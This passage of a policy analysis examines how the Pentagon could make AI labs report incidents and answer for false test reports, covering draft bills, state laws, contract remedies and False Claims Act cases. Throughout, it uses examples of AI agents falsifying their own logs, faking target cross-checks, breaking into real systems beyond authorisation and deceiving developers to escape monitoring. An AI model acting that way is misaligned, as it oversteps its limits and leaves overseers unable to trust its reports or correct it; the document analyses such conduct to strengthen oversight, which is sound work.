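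Labs might fairly object to an assessor who had just spent a year inside a rival, and there may be too few qualified people with clearances for a random draw to mean much. Repeating the tests would also catch only false or careless results. The engineers in Gujarat could find the true level of pollution, but a second AI assessor who runs the same weak test will get the same wrong answer, so the second team would need some test scenarios of its own.

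The case for other changes is based on how existing schemes have failed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public archive in a standard format, having seen employers replace old audits with new ones at the same web address. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took down a report showing low ratios for two groups. An archive would make it harder to replace or remove audits in this way, but nobody has shown that it would make hiring fairer.

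The GCC High case suggests that agencies shouldn't deploy a product widely before its review is finished. The 737 MAX case suggests that a supplier shouldn't decide which changes are minor. Both rules seem right, but they would slow purchases. A rule against early deployment would also conflict with Hegseth's aim of deploying new models within 30 days.

The Pentagon could test some of these ideas on the many firms that build products on the frontier labs' models. A trial on the labs themselves would include only eight companies, too few to show anything. Half the firms could hire their own assessors and half could be assigned assessors from a central pool, with the same government team rechecking a sample from both groups. The Pentagon would also have to act on bad results, since the factories that cleaned up in Gujarat were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator.

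## Duties to report incidents and concerning model behavior

A defense contract can require an AI lab to tell the Pentagon within days if its engineers see concerning behavior, such as an agent changing its own log. Engineers can notice this without an agreed measure of alignment, and their messages can later prove that they knew. The government could therefore enforce such a duty now, while tests and certificates for alignment are still unreliable. The main weakness is that a lab can report only what it has noticed.

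### The 72-hour rule for cyber incidents

Defense contracts already impose a similar duty for computer security. DFARS clause 252.204-7012 requires a contractor to report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it. Reportable incidents include actions with a "potentially adverse effect" on a system that handles controlled unclassified information, so the contractor can't wait for proof that an intruder copied anything. The contractor must also look for compromised computers and accounts, hand over any malicious software it isolates, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give investigators access on request.

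The clause's text explicitly extends it to commercial subcontractors that handle this information. An AI reporting clause could include similar language to cover labs that sell through an integrator.

The best evidence of under-reporting predates the current rule. In a 2014 report on contractors that move troops and equipment for US Transportation Command, the Senate Armed Services Committee identified at least 20 successful intrusions by sophisticated hackers in a single year. The command had learned of only two. Some contractors had not reported intrusions, and other government agencies had failed to pass on what they knew. Congress then made reporting mandatory for such contractors. It is hard to tell how much that helped, because incidents that a company hides or never notices are difficult to count.

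An AI agent that broke into a contractor's network might trigger the existing clause, but one that falsely claimed to have checked a file would not.

### What labs would report under the Gillibrand bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would extend reporting duties to model behavior. She introduced it on June 2 as *S. 4656* (2026), and it went to the Armed Services Committee. Section 5 would require the Pentagon to put a reporting clause in new agreements with frontier labs starting 30 days after enactment, and in existing ones within 90 days. The requirement covers contracts and any "other agreement", which should include the OTs that labs often sign.

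The deadline for the first report depends on what happened:

| Incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them, including attempts by a model itself | 72 hours after discovery |
| Attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive AI information or systems | 72 hours |
| A compromise in the supply chain that could affect a model the Pentagon uses | 72 hours |
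| Tampering with training data, standing instructions, filters, monitoring or tests | 72 hours |
| A serious vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| "Materially concerning model behavior" that the lab has not already disclosed | 7 days |
| Anything else on which the Secretary decides he needs timely notice | No deadline |

The entry on model behavior is the closest Congress has come to an alignment requirement for suppliers. It covers deceptive behavior, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action. A lab that learned its model had been falsifying cross-checks on proposed targets would have to report this, even if the model had behaved that way since delivery. The GSA clause, by contrast, calls for notice when a model changes.

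How much labs must report depends on the word "materially". A model can misbehave in hundreds of staged test runs, and the Pentagon wouldn't want a separate report on each. The entry also covers materially increased abilities in cyber offense and automated AI research, so a lab might have to report almost every new frontier model because it is more capable than the last. The seven days start when the lab discovers behavior listed in the Pentagon's guidance, or behavior that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". The Pentagon would have 90 days to write that guidance, so labs signing new agreements could owe reports for two months before they saw any official examples.

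A report must describe, as far as the lab knows, what happened and when, which model was involved, how the incident might affect military operations and what the lab has done about it. The lab sends it first to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the post Emil Michael held when he wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic. The Pentagon then passes it to the contracting officer, its AI and information chiefs, its acquisition chief, the National Security Agency's AI security center and Cyber Command. The Pentagon must also notify the House and Senate Armed Services committees within seven days of receiving the report.

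This distribution would help other users of the same model, who might otherwise never hear about the fault. But the lab would also be sending evidence against its own product to people who influence its next award. The bill requires procedures to protect trade secrets and preserves legal privilege, but it doesn't shield a lab from liability or from losing business over a report. It also contains no protection for whistleblowers and no penalty for failing to report, so the Pentagon would have to rely on its ordinary contract remedies.

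The Secretary also decides which models count as frontier models, and the bill sets no deadline for him to name any. A secretary who saw reporting as another "blocker" could keep the list short.

The reporting duty may also miss developers whose models reach the Pentagon through an integrator, because it falls on a company that develops or provides a frontier model to the Pentagon "under a covered contract". Palantir would clearly have to report what it discovered about the copy of Claude in Maven. Anthropic's engineers know the model best, but the company might have no duty to report on that copy, because the bill doesn't require Palantir to pass the clause on.

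### Approval for high-consequence uses

Most of the bill's other duties fall on the Pentagon. The Pentagon would need special approval to deploy AI for lethal targeting, for cyber operations outside its own networks, for autonomous weapons, or for analyzing individual Americans. An official at least as senior as an under secretary, or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to determine in writing that the necessary work was complete, including realistic testing, legal review, a record of known failure modes, reliable logs, and procedures for overriding the system or carrying on without it. The Pentagon would normally notify Congress 15 days before first use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

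The copy of Claude that proposed targets in Maven would have needed this approval. The fuel agent might not have, because the bill mentions "mission-critical logistics" when it defines high-consequence uses but leaves it off the mandatory list, so the Secretary would have to add it. The bill also sets no pass mark for the tests, and officials complete each step only "as appropriate to the application". An under secretary could therefore approve a poorly tested system, but only in writing.

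Approval supports the reporting duty because it requires the Pentagon to keep logs and monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon would then discover some incidents without the lab's help.

Gillibrand's bill would also write versions of Anthropic's two prohibitions into law. With exceptions, it would bar the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons or using AI to track and profile people in the United States. These restrictions would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it bought from, but they also give senators who oppose them a reason to vote against the bill's reporting clause.

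### Narrower proposals

In October 2026 Gillibrand joined Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, in the shorter bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Its 90-day certifications would apply to Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, and it would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules. According to Vincent, labs would report national security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that it is material.

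They would also have to disclose who has access to their model weights, what security measures they use, and any past evasions of safeguards or unprompted autonomous actions. Disclosing past behavior is a useful addition because Gillibrand's earlier clause is about reporting new discoveries and probably doesn't cover something the lab already knew when it signed. Before deploying an agent, an official could use this history to decide what it may do.

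The $100 million threshold exempts small companies but leaves gaps. The agreements that four labs signed in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, so the rules would need to specify whether the threshold applies to an agreement's ceiling or to the money actually spent. A lab that earned most of its military revenue through integrators could also fall below the threshold.

In the House, the Armed Services subcommittee on cyber and technology proposed a single Pentagon program to collect and analyze reports of AI incidents, in Section 1501 of its May draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. An incident could be an AI system causing unintended harm, operating outside its approved limits, or behaving in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm (a near miss). For the most serious cases, the Pentagon would need a plan to correct the fault, and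 proof that the measures were in place, before it continued using the system.

If the fuel agent tried to cancel another unit's delivery and an officer stopped it, the attempt could count as a near miss under the proposed program, and other depots using the agent could learn of it. But the law firm Wiley points out in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that the draft does not make clear who must report. It invites contractors and subcontractors at every tier to make protected disclosures but does not clearly require them to. The firm also warns that broad reporting could make companies hesitant to show the government unfinished models.

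Representative Ronny Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) is weaker still. It would have the Pentagon write voluntary guidance to help AI contractors guard against spies and disloyal employees. The guidance could improve security, but the amendment doesn't require contractors to report anything, and it addresses the conduct of people rather than models.

By mid-November, none of these proposals had become law. The House had passed its defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. In the Senate, a July vote to move toward debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the two chambers as still reconciling their versions in October.

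A duty to report insider threats probably has a better chance of surviving those talks than a duty to report deceptive models. The summary of a Fox television interview, *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, credits Banks with language in the defense bill that would make AI contractors report potential insider threats. The summary doesn't mention deceptive models. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that section 803 of the House bill would limit which clauses the Pentagon can apply to commercial products. That limit could block a reporting clause, though the clause would be safer if Congress required it by name.

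Congress may also require reports from labs whether or not they sell to the military. PYMNTS describes a bipartisan House draft that would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. That would solve the integrator problem, but the Pentagon would depend on Commerce to pass the reports on.

### One break-in under the different rules

Break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests show how the definitions would work. In the fourth case, a Claude model gained access to another organization's real system in January 2026, and Anthropic found out only in August. Suppose that Gillibrand's bill had been law throughout, that Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement, and that the Secretary had designated the model.

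The break-in best fits "unauthorized autonomous action" because the real target's owner had not authorized it. Anthropic could object that it had asked the model to hack something and told it that the targets were simulated, but Anthropic's own assessment faulted the models. A reasonable person would probably consider the incident material. The clause applies even though the model was working for Anthropic at the time, because it covers incidents involving any model the contractor develops.

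If Anthropic's staff recognized the break-in on August 10, the first report would be due by August 17, and the committees in Congress would be notified by August 24. The seven months before August 10 wouldn't count, because the reporting period starts at discovery. If the hacked system had held the weights of an AI model, and the model had tried to get into it on its own initiative, the deadline would have been 72 hours.

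Anthropic might also have had an argument for not reporting the fourth case at all. It had already found three similar break-ins, and the bill covers concerning behavior only if the lab had "not previously disclosed" it. A lab that had reported the first three could claim that the Pentagon already knew its models did this. A cautious lawyer could prepare the same argument in advance by disclosing at signing that the model "may exceed its authority". The drafters should require labs to report each serious event, even if they have already disclosed the general behavior.

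State laws set a higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The term mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report similar incidents.

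| Rule | Would the January break-in count? | Deadline if it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand bill | Probably | 7 days after discovery |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Probably | 7 days after the lab discovers it is material |
| House program (section 1501) | Probably not, because the test was not part of the Pentagon's own use of AI | "Prompt" |
| Jackson amendment | No duty to report | None |
| Existing cyber clause | Only if the break-in affected a defense contractor's covered system; that contractor would report it | 72 hours after the contractor discovers it |
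| California | Probably not, if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive Anthropic | 15 days |
| New York | Probably not, for similar reasons | 72 hours |

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is one-fifth as long as California's, but a shorter deadline doesn't help with events that neither state defines as reportable. For a military buyer, a broad definition of an incident matters more than getting reports a few days sooner, except when someone has stolen the model's weights or an agent is still causing damage.

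### Labs that don't look

Anthropic came across the January break-in while collecting records for METR. A lab that never examined its records would have had nothing to report. Suppose two labs' models each break into ten systems in a year. The first lab searches its records thoroughly and reports eight cases, while the second barely looks and reports one. An official who compares the totals will prefer the second lab, and the first lab's managers may wonder why they pay for the search.

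The Anthropic dispute makes this worry more serious because the D.C. Circuit treated Claude's refusals as evidence of a supply chain risk, and a report of deception would look more damaging than a refusal.

The usual response is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish those who report. The Pentagon already tells its officials that a reported cyber incident is not, by itself, evidence of inadequate security. Section 1501 would similarly protect a person who reports in good faith from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley thinks this may protect contractors less than they hope, and the word "alone" would still allow an official to take such action after finding a second reason.

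American civil aviation has a stronger safe harbor. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA program within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, and NASA removes the pilot's name before sharing the lesson. This anonymity would be difficult to copy for AI, because officials could often guess which of the eight suppliers on classified networks had reported, and the people using that supplier's model need to know about the problem anyway.

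The Pentagon can't promise to ignore what labs report. If a lab reports that its agent alters logs, the commander using the agent should restrict it that day. The contract could allow this while barring officials from counting a prompt, complete report against the lab in performance reviews or later competitions. It could withhold that protection from a lab that knew of an incident and didn't report it. The lab's other customers might still sue it. A 2015 federal law protects companies that share cyber threat data from some lawsuits, but it was due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress extended it, and it wasn't written to cover reports that a model lies to its users.

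Safe harbors reduce the consequences for a lab of finding a fault, but they don't require it to look for one. The contract could require the lab to search a fixed share of its test and internal transcripts every month, by an agreed method, and report how many it searched and what it found. This would make it easy to distinguish a lab that found no incidents in 50 million transcripts from one that reported no incidents without searching any. The clause could also count the reporting deadline from when the lab should have discovered the behavior with reasonable care, though the parties would argue about what was reasonable.

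Neither Senate bill appears to set a minimum for how hard a lab must search. Gillibrand's would require the Pentagon to monitor its own high-consequence systems, but that monitoring wouldn't have caught a break-in during a lab's private test. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have gone further, urging the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models try to escape closed environments, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that would set up a body to review incidents. If such a board could demand a lab's records after a serious event, deliberately not looking would become riskier for the lab.

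Whistleblowers matter most when a lab has found something and its managers decide not to report it. Section 1501 prohibits retaliation only by the Pentagon, so it wouldn't stop a lab from firing an engineer who told the Pentagon about an altered log. Existing federal law forbids defense contractors to punish employees who disclose a violation of law related to a contract, but its protection for staff at a lab with only an OT is less certain. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff at frontier developers, mainly when they warn of catastrophic danger, so reports of falsified maintenance records would rarely qualify. A federal reporting clause should explicitly protect the lab's employees and subcontractors, give them a Pentagon office to contact directly, and apply to OTs as well as ordinary contracts.

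## What happens when a supplier breaks its promise

Suppose the Pentagon learns that its fuel agent has been altering its log and that the developer knew. The Pentagon can do anything from withholding a payment to suing for fraud. The milder remedies depend on the contract, but fraud liability applies even if the contract doesn't mention it.

### From a withheld payment to exclusion

The government's mildest response is to refuse payment. Under an ordinary commercial contract, it owes money only for work that meets the requirements, so an official can reject an AI agent that failed its acceptance test. Refusing payment is little use if the Pentagon has already paid for a year's access.

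The official can also make the supplier fix the fault at its own cost. The standard clause for commercial purchases has long let the government demand repair, replacement or a price reduction, if it acts within a reasonable time after it discovers the defect or should have discovered it. Retraining a model may take longer than replacing a broken radio and may create new faults, so the quickest correction is probably to restore the last version that passed its tests. Under the same clause, the supplier normally does not have to pay for knock-on damage. If a faulty agent cancels a fuel delivery and grounds a squadron, the supplier may have to repair the agent but not pay for the lost flights, unless an express warranty covers them.

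If the supplier still doesn't perform, the government can terminate the contract for cause, usually after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. But if a judge later decides that the supplier wasn't at fault, the supplier can recover payment for its work and the reasonable costs of stopping. The government can also terminate for its own convenience, without alleging a breach. An official who isn't sure that a supplier failed to make "reasonable efforts" may well prefer this option.

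Officials also rate contractors' performance in a government-wide database that other officials consult before awarding later contracts. A poor rating could seriously hurt a drone-software firm with ten competitors, but it matters less to one of the eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

An agency can debar a company for fraud or a serious breach, which shuts the company out of new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. Debarment is meant to protect the government rather than punish the company, so a company can often avoid it by dismissing the people responsible and improving its controls. Agencies can also make exceptions for a supplier they need. Debarment normally requires misconduct, unlike the supply chain risk designation that Hegseth used against Anthropic.

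Under an OT agreement, the government has only the contractual remedies that the parties negotiated, as Tillipman notes. They might agree that the lab receives its next payment only when its model passes the behavior tests. The FAR's rules on performance ratings and debarment don't govern OTs, though few officials would knowingly sign an OT with an excluded company. The parties don't need to negotiate fraud liability, because the False Claims Act covers demands for federal money under any kind of agreement.

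Threats to end the relationship are least credible against a supplier that the military can't quickly replace. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Such a supplier has little reason to believe that the Pentagon will switch off its model over one altered log. It should find a price cut more believable, because the commander keeps the tool and only the supplier loses money. A fraud suit also leaves the tool running, and the Justice Department, rather than the commander, decides whether to bring one.

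### What the supplier can do

A supplier that thinks the government is wrong usually has to keep working and argue about money later. Under the Contract Disputes Act, which governs ordinary federal contracts, it submits a claim to the contracting officer, who may be the official it disagrees with. It can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Suppose the Pentagon withholds $500,000 from the fuel agent's developer over the canceled delivery, and the developer blames the permissions the integrator set. The developer would have to keep the agent running and might recover its money years later.

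Waiting for a ruling is tolerable when the dispute is over an invoice, but much less so when it is over a use restriction. If analysts used a model for surveillance that the contract prohibited, a ruling would come long after the surveillance. The lab might also recover very little, since the Pentagon would have paid for the queries and the lab would struggle to show a financial loss. The lab could try to withdraw the model, but Tillipman points out that by then the conduct has already occurred.

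Other transactions (OTs) fall outside the Contract Disputes Act. The parties can copy the Act's procedures into their agreement or write their own, but they don't have to do either.

### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War to deal with fraudulent contractors. To win a case, the government must show that a company knowingly made a false claim for payment or a false statement supporting one, and that the falsehood was material.

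A claim for payment can be false because of what it leaves out. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where many of the staff lacked required licenses or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, a public insurance program, using codes for particular treatments and types of staff. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it includes specific statements about a service but omits violations that make those statements misleading.

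A company acts **knowingly** if it knows the truth, deliberately avoids learning it, or recklessly disregards it, so an honest mistake isn't enough. Since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, judges ask what the company actually believed, not whether its lawyers can later find a reasonable reading of the rule under which it complied. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a drug maker that asked the government to change the wording of a pricing rule. The government refused, and an appeals court treated the exchange as a sign that the company understood the rule it allegedly broke.

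A falsehood is **material** if it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. In *Escobar* the Court called this standard demanding, and a minor violation doesn't meet it. A requirement also doesn't become material just because the government labels it a condition of payment. The White House told agencies to identify their unbiased AI requirements as "material", which helps in a later fraud case but doesn't settle it. Some requirements are obvious without a label, and the Court's example was that any supplier should realize that guns ordered by the government have to shoot. A truthful log seems similarly basic for an agent that works unsupervised.

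A company that loses a False Claims Act case pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 (in 2025) for each false claim.

Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf. Willett (2026) explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the whistleblower files the suit under seal, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take it over. If it declines, the whistleblower may continue alone. Successful whistleblowers usually receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

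The Act also protects employees from retaliation when they try to stop fraud on the government, whether their employer has a standard contract or an OT. But employees can easily fail to qualify for that protection. Brook Jackson, the whistleblower in the case that Willett decided, worked on trials of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine and lost her job the day she took her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration. Her retaliation claim failed because she hadn't adequately alleged either that she did something the Act protects or that her employer knew about it. An engineer at an AI lab would probably have a stronger claim if she wrote that the company was giving the Pentagon false test results than if she wrote only that the model worried her.

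The government also had Jackson's fraud suit dismissed. It first declined to join the suit, then intervened to argue that it lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026. If the Pentagon depended on a lab's model, the government could try to end a whistleblower's suit against the lab in the same way.

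Some defendants argue that these private suits are unconstitutional because whistleblowers exercise the government's power without holding office. A federal judge in Florida agreed in 2024, but the Eleventh Circuit vacated the ruling on September 1, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument about appointments and sent two others, about the president's executive power, back to the lower court. Similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide, but whistleblowers can still sue for now.

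### What cybersecurity suppliers promised

The Justice Department began using the Act systematically against poor cybersecurity in October 2021. In fiscal 2025 it reached nine cybersecurity settlements worth $52 million, according to Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026). That was under 1% of the $6.8 billion it recovered under the Act that year.

The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes the clearest case. In January 2021, MORSECORP told the Pentagon that it scored 104 out of 110 on the required security controls. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP left the old score in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The company admitted these facts, whereas most of the other companies settled without a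 finding or admission of liability.

Georgia Tech's research arm reported a score of 98 for its whole campus. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government alleged that the campus had no single computer system to score and that the figure described a "fictitious" environment. The government also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defense research for the Pentagon had no working antivirus software.

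Raytheon's contracts required a written security plan. The Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* describes allegations that the company had no such plan for an internal system it used on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. Nightwing joined the settlement even though it acquired the business responsible only after the alleged violations.

At least three companies reached settlements in 2026. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, had given itself a perfect score of 110, but Pentagon assessors gave it −170 (National Law Review, *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement*, 2026). Honeywell Aerospace settled allegations that one of its networks had fallen short of the required standard for more than three years (Department of Justice, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*, 2026). ILC, which makes aerospace equipment, allegedly stored sensitive data with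 an outside cloud company that lacked proper safeguards (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026).

| Supplier | Year | Settlement | Who raised the problem | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | A whistleblower | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | A former director of engineering | $1,512,000 |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | Two former members of its cybersecurity team | $201,250 |
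| LOGZONE | 2026 | $507,144 | Pentagon assessors | None |
| Honeywell Aerospace | 2026 | $2,042,518 | A former employee | $375,823 |
| ILC | 2026 | $13 million | Its former director of cybersecurity | $2.35 million |

Whistleblowers brought five of these six cases, and the government found the sixth by inspecting the supplier. Without the whistleblowers' suits, the government might never have learned of most of these violations. The constitutional challenge is therefore worth watching, particularly while the Pentagon's program of outside cybersecurity assessments is suspended.

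The settlements are weaker evidence that the Act deters large companies. Raytheon's parent, RTX, had sales of about $81 billion in 2024, so the $8.4 million settlement was less than an hour's revenue. The cases are also slow. The Raytheon whistleblower sued in 2021 over conduct dating back to 2015, and the company settled in 2025. An AI model in use when such a case began would probably be retired long before it ended.

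Judges have barely tested the government's legal theories, because suppliers prefer to settle. Arnold & Porter's *Schools Back in Session* (2025) counted fourteen settlements by September 2025 and found no defendant that had kept litigating after a motion to dismiss.

Most of these companies were careless with their own networks, but an alignment case would usually be about a faulty product. The closest parallel is Illumina, which sold gene-sequencing machines to the government. It paid $9.8 million over allegations that the machines' software had security flaws and that the company lacked adequate ways to find and fix them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Recent Developments in FCA Cybersecurity Enforcement for Government Contractors*.

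### Two statements about the same model

Suppose the fuel agent's developer reports to the Pentagon that it ran the 30,000 tests in Attachment 1 and found no violations. Its records show that the agent altered its log in 40 runs and that a manager messaged staff to leave those runs out. The records prove the report false, and the message shows that the company knew. Because the contract prohibited releasing a version that failed, the Pentagon's decision to accept and pay for the agent also depended on the report. The government could prove all this without defining alignment.

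The Justice Department already pursues this kind of fraud in other industries. According to Gibson Dunn, two asphalt companies agreed in February 2026 to pay $30 million over allegations that they had skipped required tests on road projects for more than a decade. They allegedly submitted data copied from earlier reports.

A developer that wrote only "the model is aligned with its users' intent" would be much harder to sue. Experts could look at the same 40 runs and disagree about whether the model was aligned overall, and the developer could claim that it sincerely believed it was. Appeals courts have split over a similar problem with hospice doctors' certifications that patients are terminally ill. The Eleventh Circuit decided in 2019 that a reasonable disagreement between doctors doesn't make a certification false. The Third Circuit decided in 2020 that a jury could still find it false.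 Under either approach, a developer would be exposed to liability if its own messages showed that it didn't believe what it wrote.

A broken promise is also hard to treat as fraud. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit rejected a suit against Detroit over its bus service for disabled people. The city had certified that it "agrees to comply" with federal rules, and the court held that a promise of future compliance is not a false statement of fact. A lab that promises to deliver an aligned model and fails may have broken its contract, but it hasn't necessarily lied. The test results required by paragraph (d) of the sample clause are a better basis for a fraud case, because they describe what has already happened.

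A true report can still mislead. If a lab's model failed the acceptance test thirteen times before passing, and the lab reported only the pass, the government could argue that the report was a half-truth of the kind in *Escobar*. But the government would find it difficult to accuse a lab of anything if the lab had no duty to run tests and made no statement about them.

The Act can also reach a lab that has no agreement with the Pentagon, because it covers anyone who *causes* another company to submit a false claim. The Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* describes a settlement with Swiss Automation, which supplied parts to the Pentagon's prime contractors, over inadequate protection of drawings. If a lab gave Palantir false test results and Palantir used them to bill the Pentagon, the lab could be liable even though no alignment clause had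 flowed down to it. But someone would first have to persuade the lab to provide test results.

Vague statements expose suppliers to a different risk. Gibson Dunn observes that the current administration uses the Act to pursue its policy and political goals. In April, for example, a technology company paid about $17.1 million over employment practices that allegedly took race and sex into account. A lab that certified its model as "ideologically neutral" might reasonably worry about who would later decide whether that was true. Certifying the number of tests it had run would be less risky.

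### What a false test report would cost

Suppose the fuel agent's contract was worth $10 million. Damages are usually the difference between the value of what the supplier promised and the value of what it delivered. If the Pentagon shows that it spent $500,000 on staff to recheck the agent's work, it has lost 5% of the contract's value:

$10 million × 5% × 3 = **$1.5 million, plus penalties**

If it instead persuades the court that an agent with an unreliable log was worthless, it has lost the whole price:

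$10 million × 3 = **$30 million, plus penalties**

For a developer that sent 24 monthly invoices, the penalties would add between about $340,000 and $670,000. They apply even if the government can't show any loss. A lab that sells through an integrator might owe fewer penalties. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a case about falsely marked vacuum tubes for Army radios, the Supreme Court based the number of penalties on the subcontractor's three shipments rather than the prime contractor's 35 invoices.

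The developer would argue for the smaller loss, because the agent did order fuel. The Pentagon would answer that it would never have accepted the agent if it had known the truth. Some courts have awarded three times the full value of research grants that recipients won with false statements, but a working logistics tool is harder to call worthless.

The developer could also expect to settle for less. According to Arnold & Porter, Georgia Tech paid double the government's loss and no penalties. On the same terms, the 5% case would cost $1 million. A court can reduce damages to double the government's loss if a company reports its own violation within 30 days and cooperates fully. The Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* reports that Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, received credit for cooperating after disclosing its own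 cybersecurity failures, and paid $1.75 million together with its private equity owner.

These differences determine whether the Act deters anyone. If a lab expected a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected damages would be $300,000 in the 5% case and $6 million if the loss were total. The smaller figure could easily be less than the cost of delaying a release to fix the model. The Pentagon could strengthen its position by pricing the tests separately. If $2 million of the $10 million was for tests that the lab never ran, the Pentagon could argue for a $2 million loss, or $6 million after tripling, without proving what the agent was worth.

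### A buyer that keeps paying

The government can weaken its own case by continuing to pay after it learns of a violation. Under *Escobar*, if it pays a claim in full despite actually knowing that the supplier violated a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. If officials learn in March that the agent alters its log but pay every invoice through December, the developer's lawyer will argue that an honest test report wouldn't have changed their decision. PubKGroup's *Court Finds Materiality Defeated by Government's Continued Payment* notes a ruling against materiality in a case where the government kept paying after news reports and congressional hearings.

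The Pentagon could reply that it had no substitute for the agent in the middle of an operation. A judge might accept that, because continued payment is strong evidence against the government but doesn't automatically decide the case, and a rumor of a defect isn't actual knowledge. Gibson Dunn reports that a Minnesota bill would add a similar principle to that state's false claims law. Still, counting continued payment as evidence weakens the government's case most against the suppliers it depends on, since it is most likely to keep paying them.

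Officials who need to keep using a faulty agent can protect the case against its developer by documenting that the fault mattered to them. They could notify the developer in writing, withhold part of the fee, set a deadline for fixing the fault, and restrict what the agent may do in the meantime.

The rule also gives a lab a selfish reason to report faults promptly. A lab that has fully disclosed that its agent alters logs is much harder to accuse of deceiving the Pentagon, and if the Pentagon keeps paying in full, the lab can cite those payments in its defense. An official who leaves such a report unread may therefore be giving up the government's fraud claim on every later invoice.

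## What compliance costs small suppliers

Suppliers pay for compliance even when nobody accuses them of breaking a promise. They pay to meet a requirement, for instance by buying a new login system, and to prove that they meet it, perhaps through an outside assessment. If they can't win work until they have the proof, they also lose money while they wait. Complaints about CMMC often lump these costs together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a reform would reduce.

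### What the Pentagon expected CMMC to cost

The Pentagon published its cost estimates with the final CMMC rule in the Federal Register (2024). They cover the assessment of one computer system and the yearly statements by a senior executive:

| Level | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, self-assessed | $5,977 a year | $4,042 a year |
| 2, self-assessed | $37,196 over three years | $48,827 over three years |
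| 2, certified by an outside assessor | $104,670 over three years | $117,768 over three years |
| 3, assessed by the Pentagon (on top of Level 2 certification) | $12,802 over three years | $44,445 over three years |

The Pentagon estimates that Level 1 costs a small firm more than a larger one, because it assumes the small firm has no cybersecurity staff and hires a consultant at $260 an hour.

A small firm spends $101,752 to get its first Level 2 certificate. Less than a third of that, $31,234, goes to the assessors for 120 hours of work. About $46,000 goes to consultants who help the firm prepare for the assessment and take part in it. Most of the rest is the cost of 126 hours of a director's time. In a 40-person machine shop, that takes the head of the firm away from running it for more than three working weeks.

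For Levels 1 and 2, the Pentagon left out the cost of the security controls themselves because its contracts already required them. Leaving it out is reasonable for existing suppliers but less fair to a company new to defense, which has to buy everything at once. Several commenters raised this problem, and the Pentagon replied that the costs were not attributable to CMMC "even for new or aspiring defense contractors".

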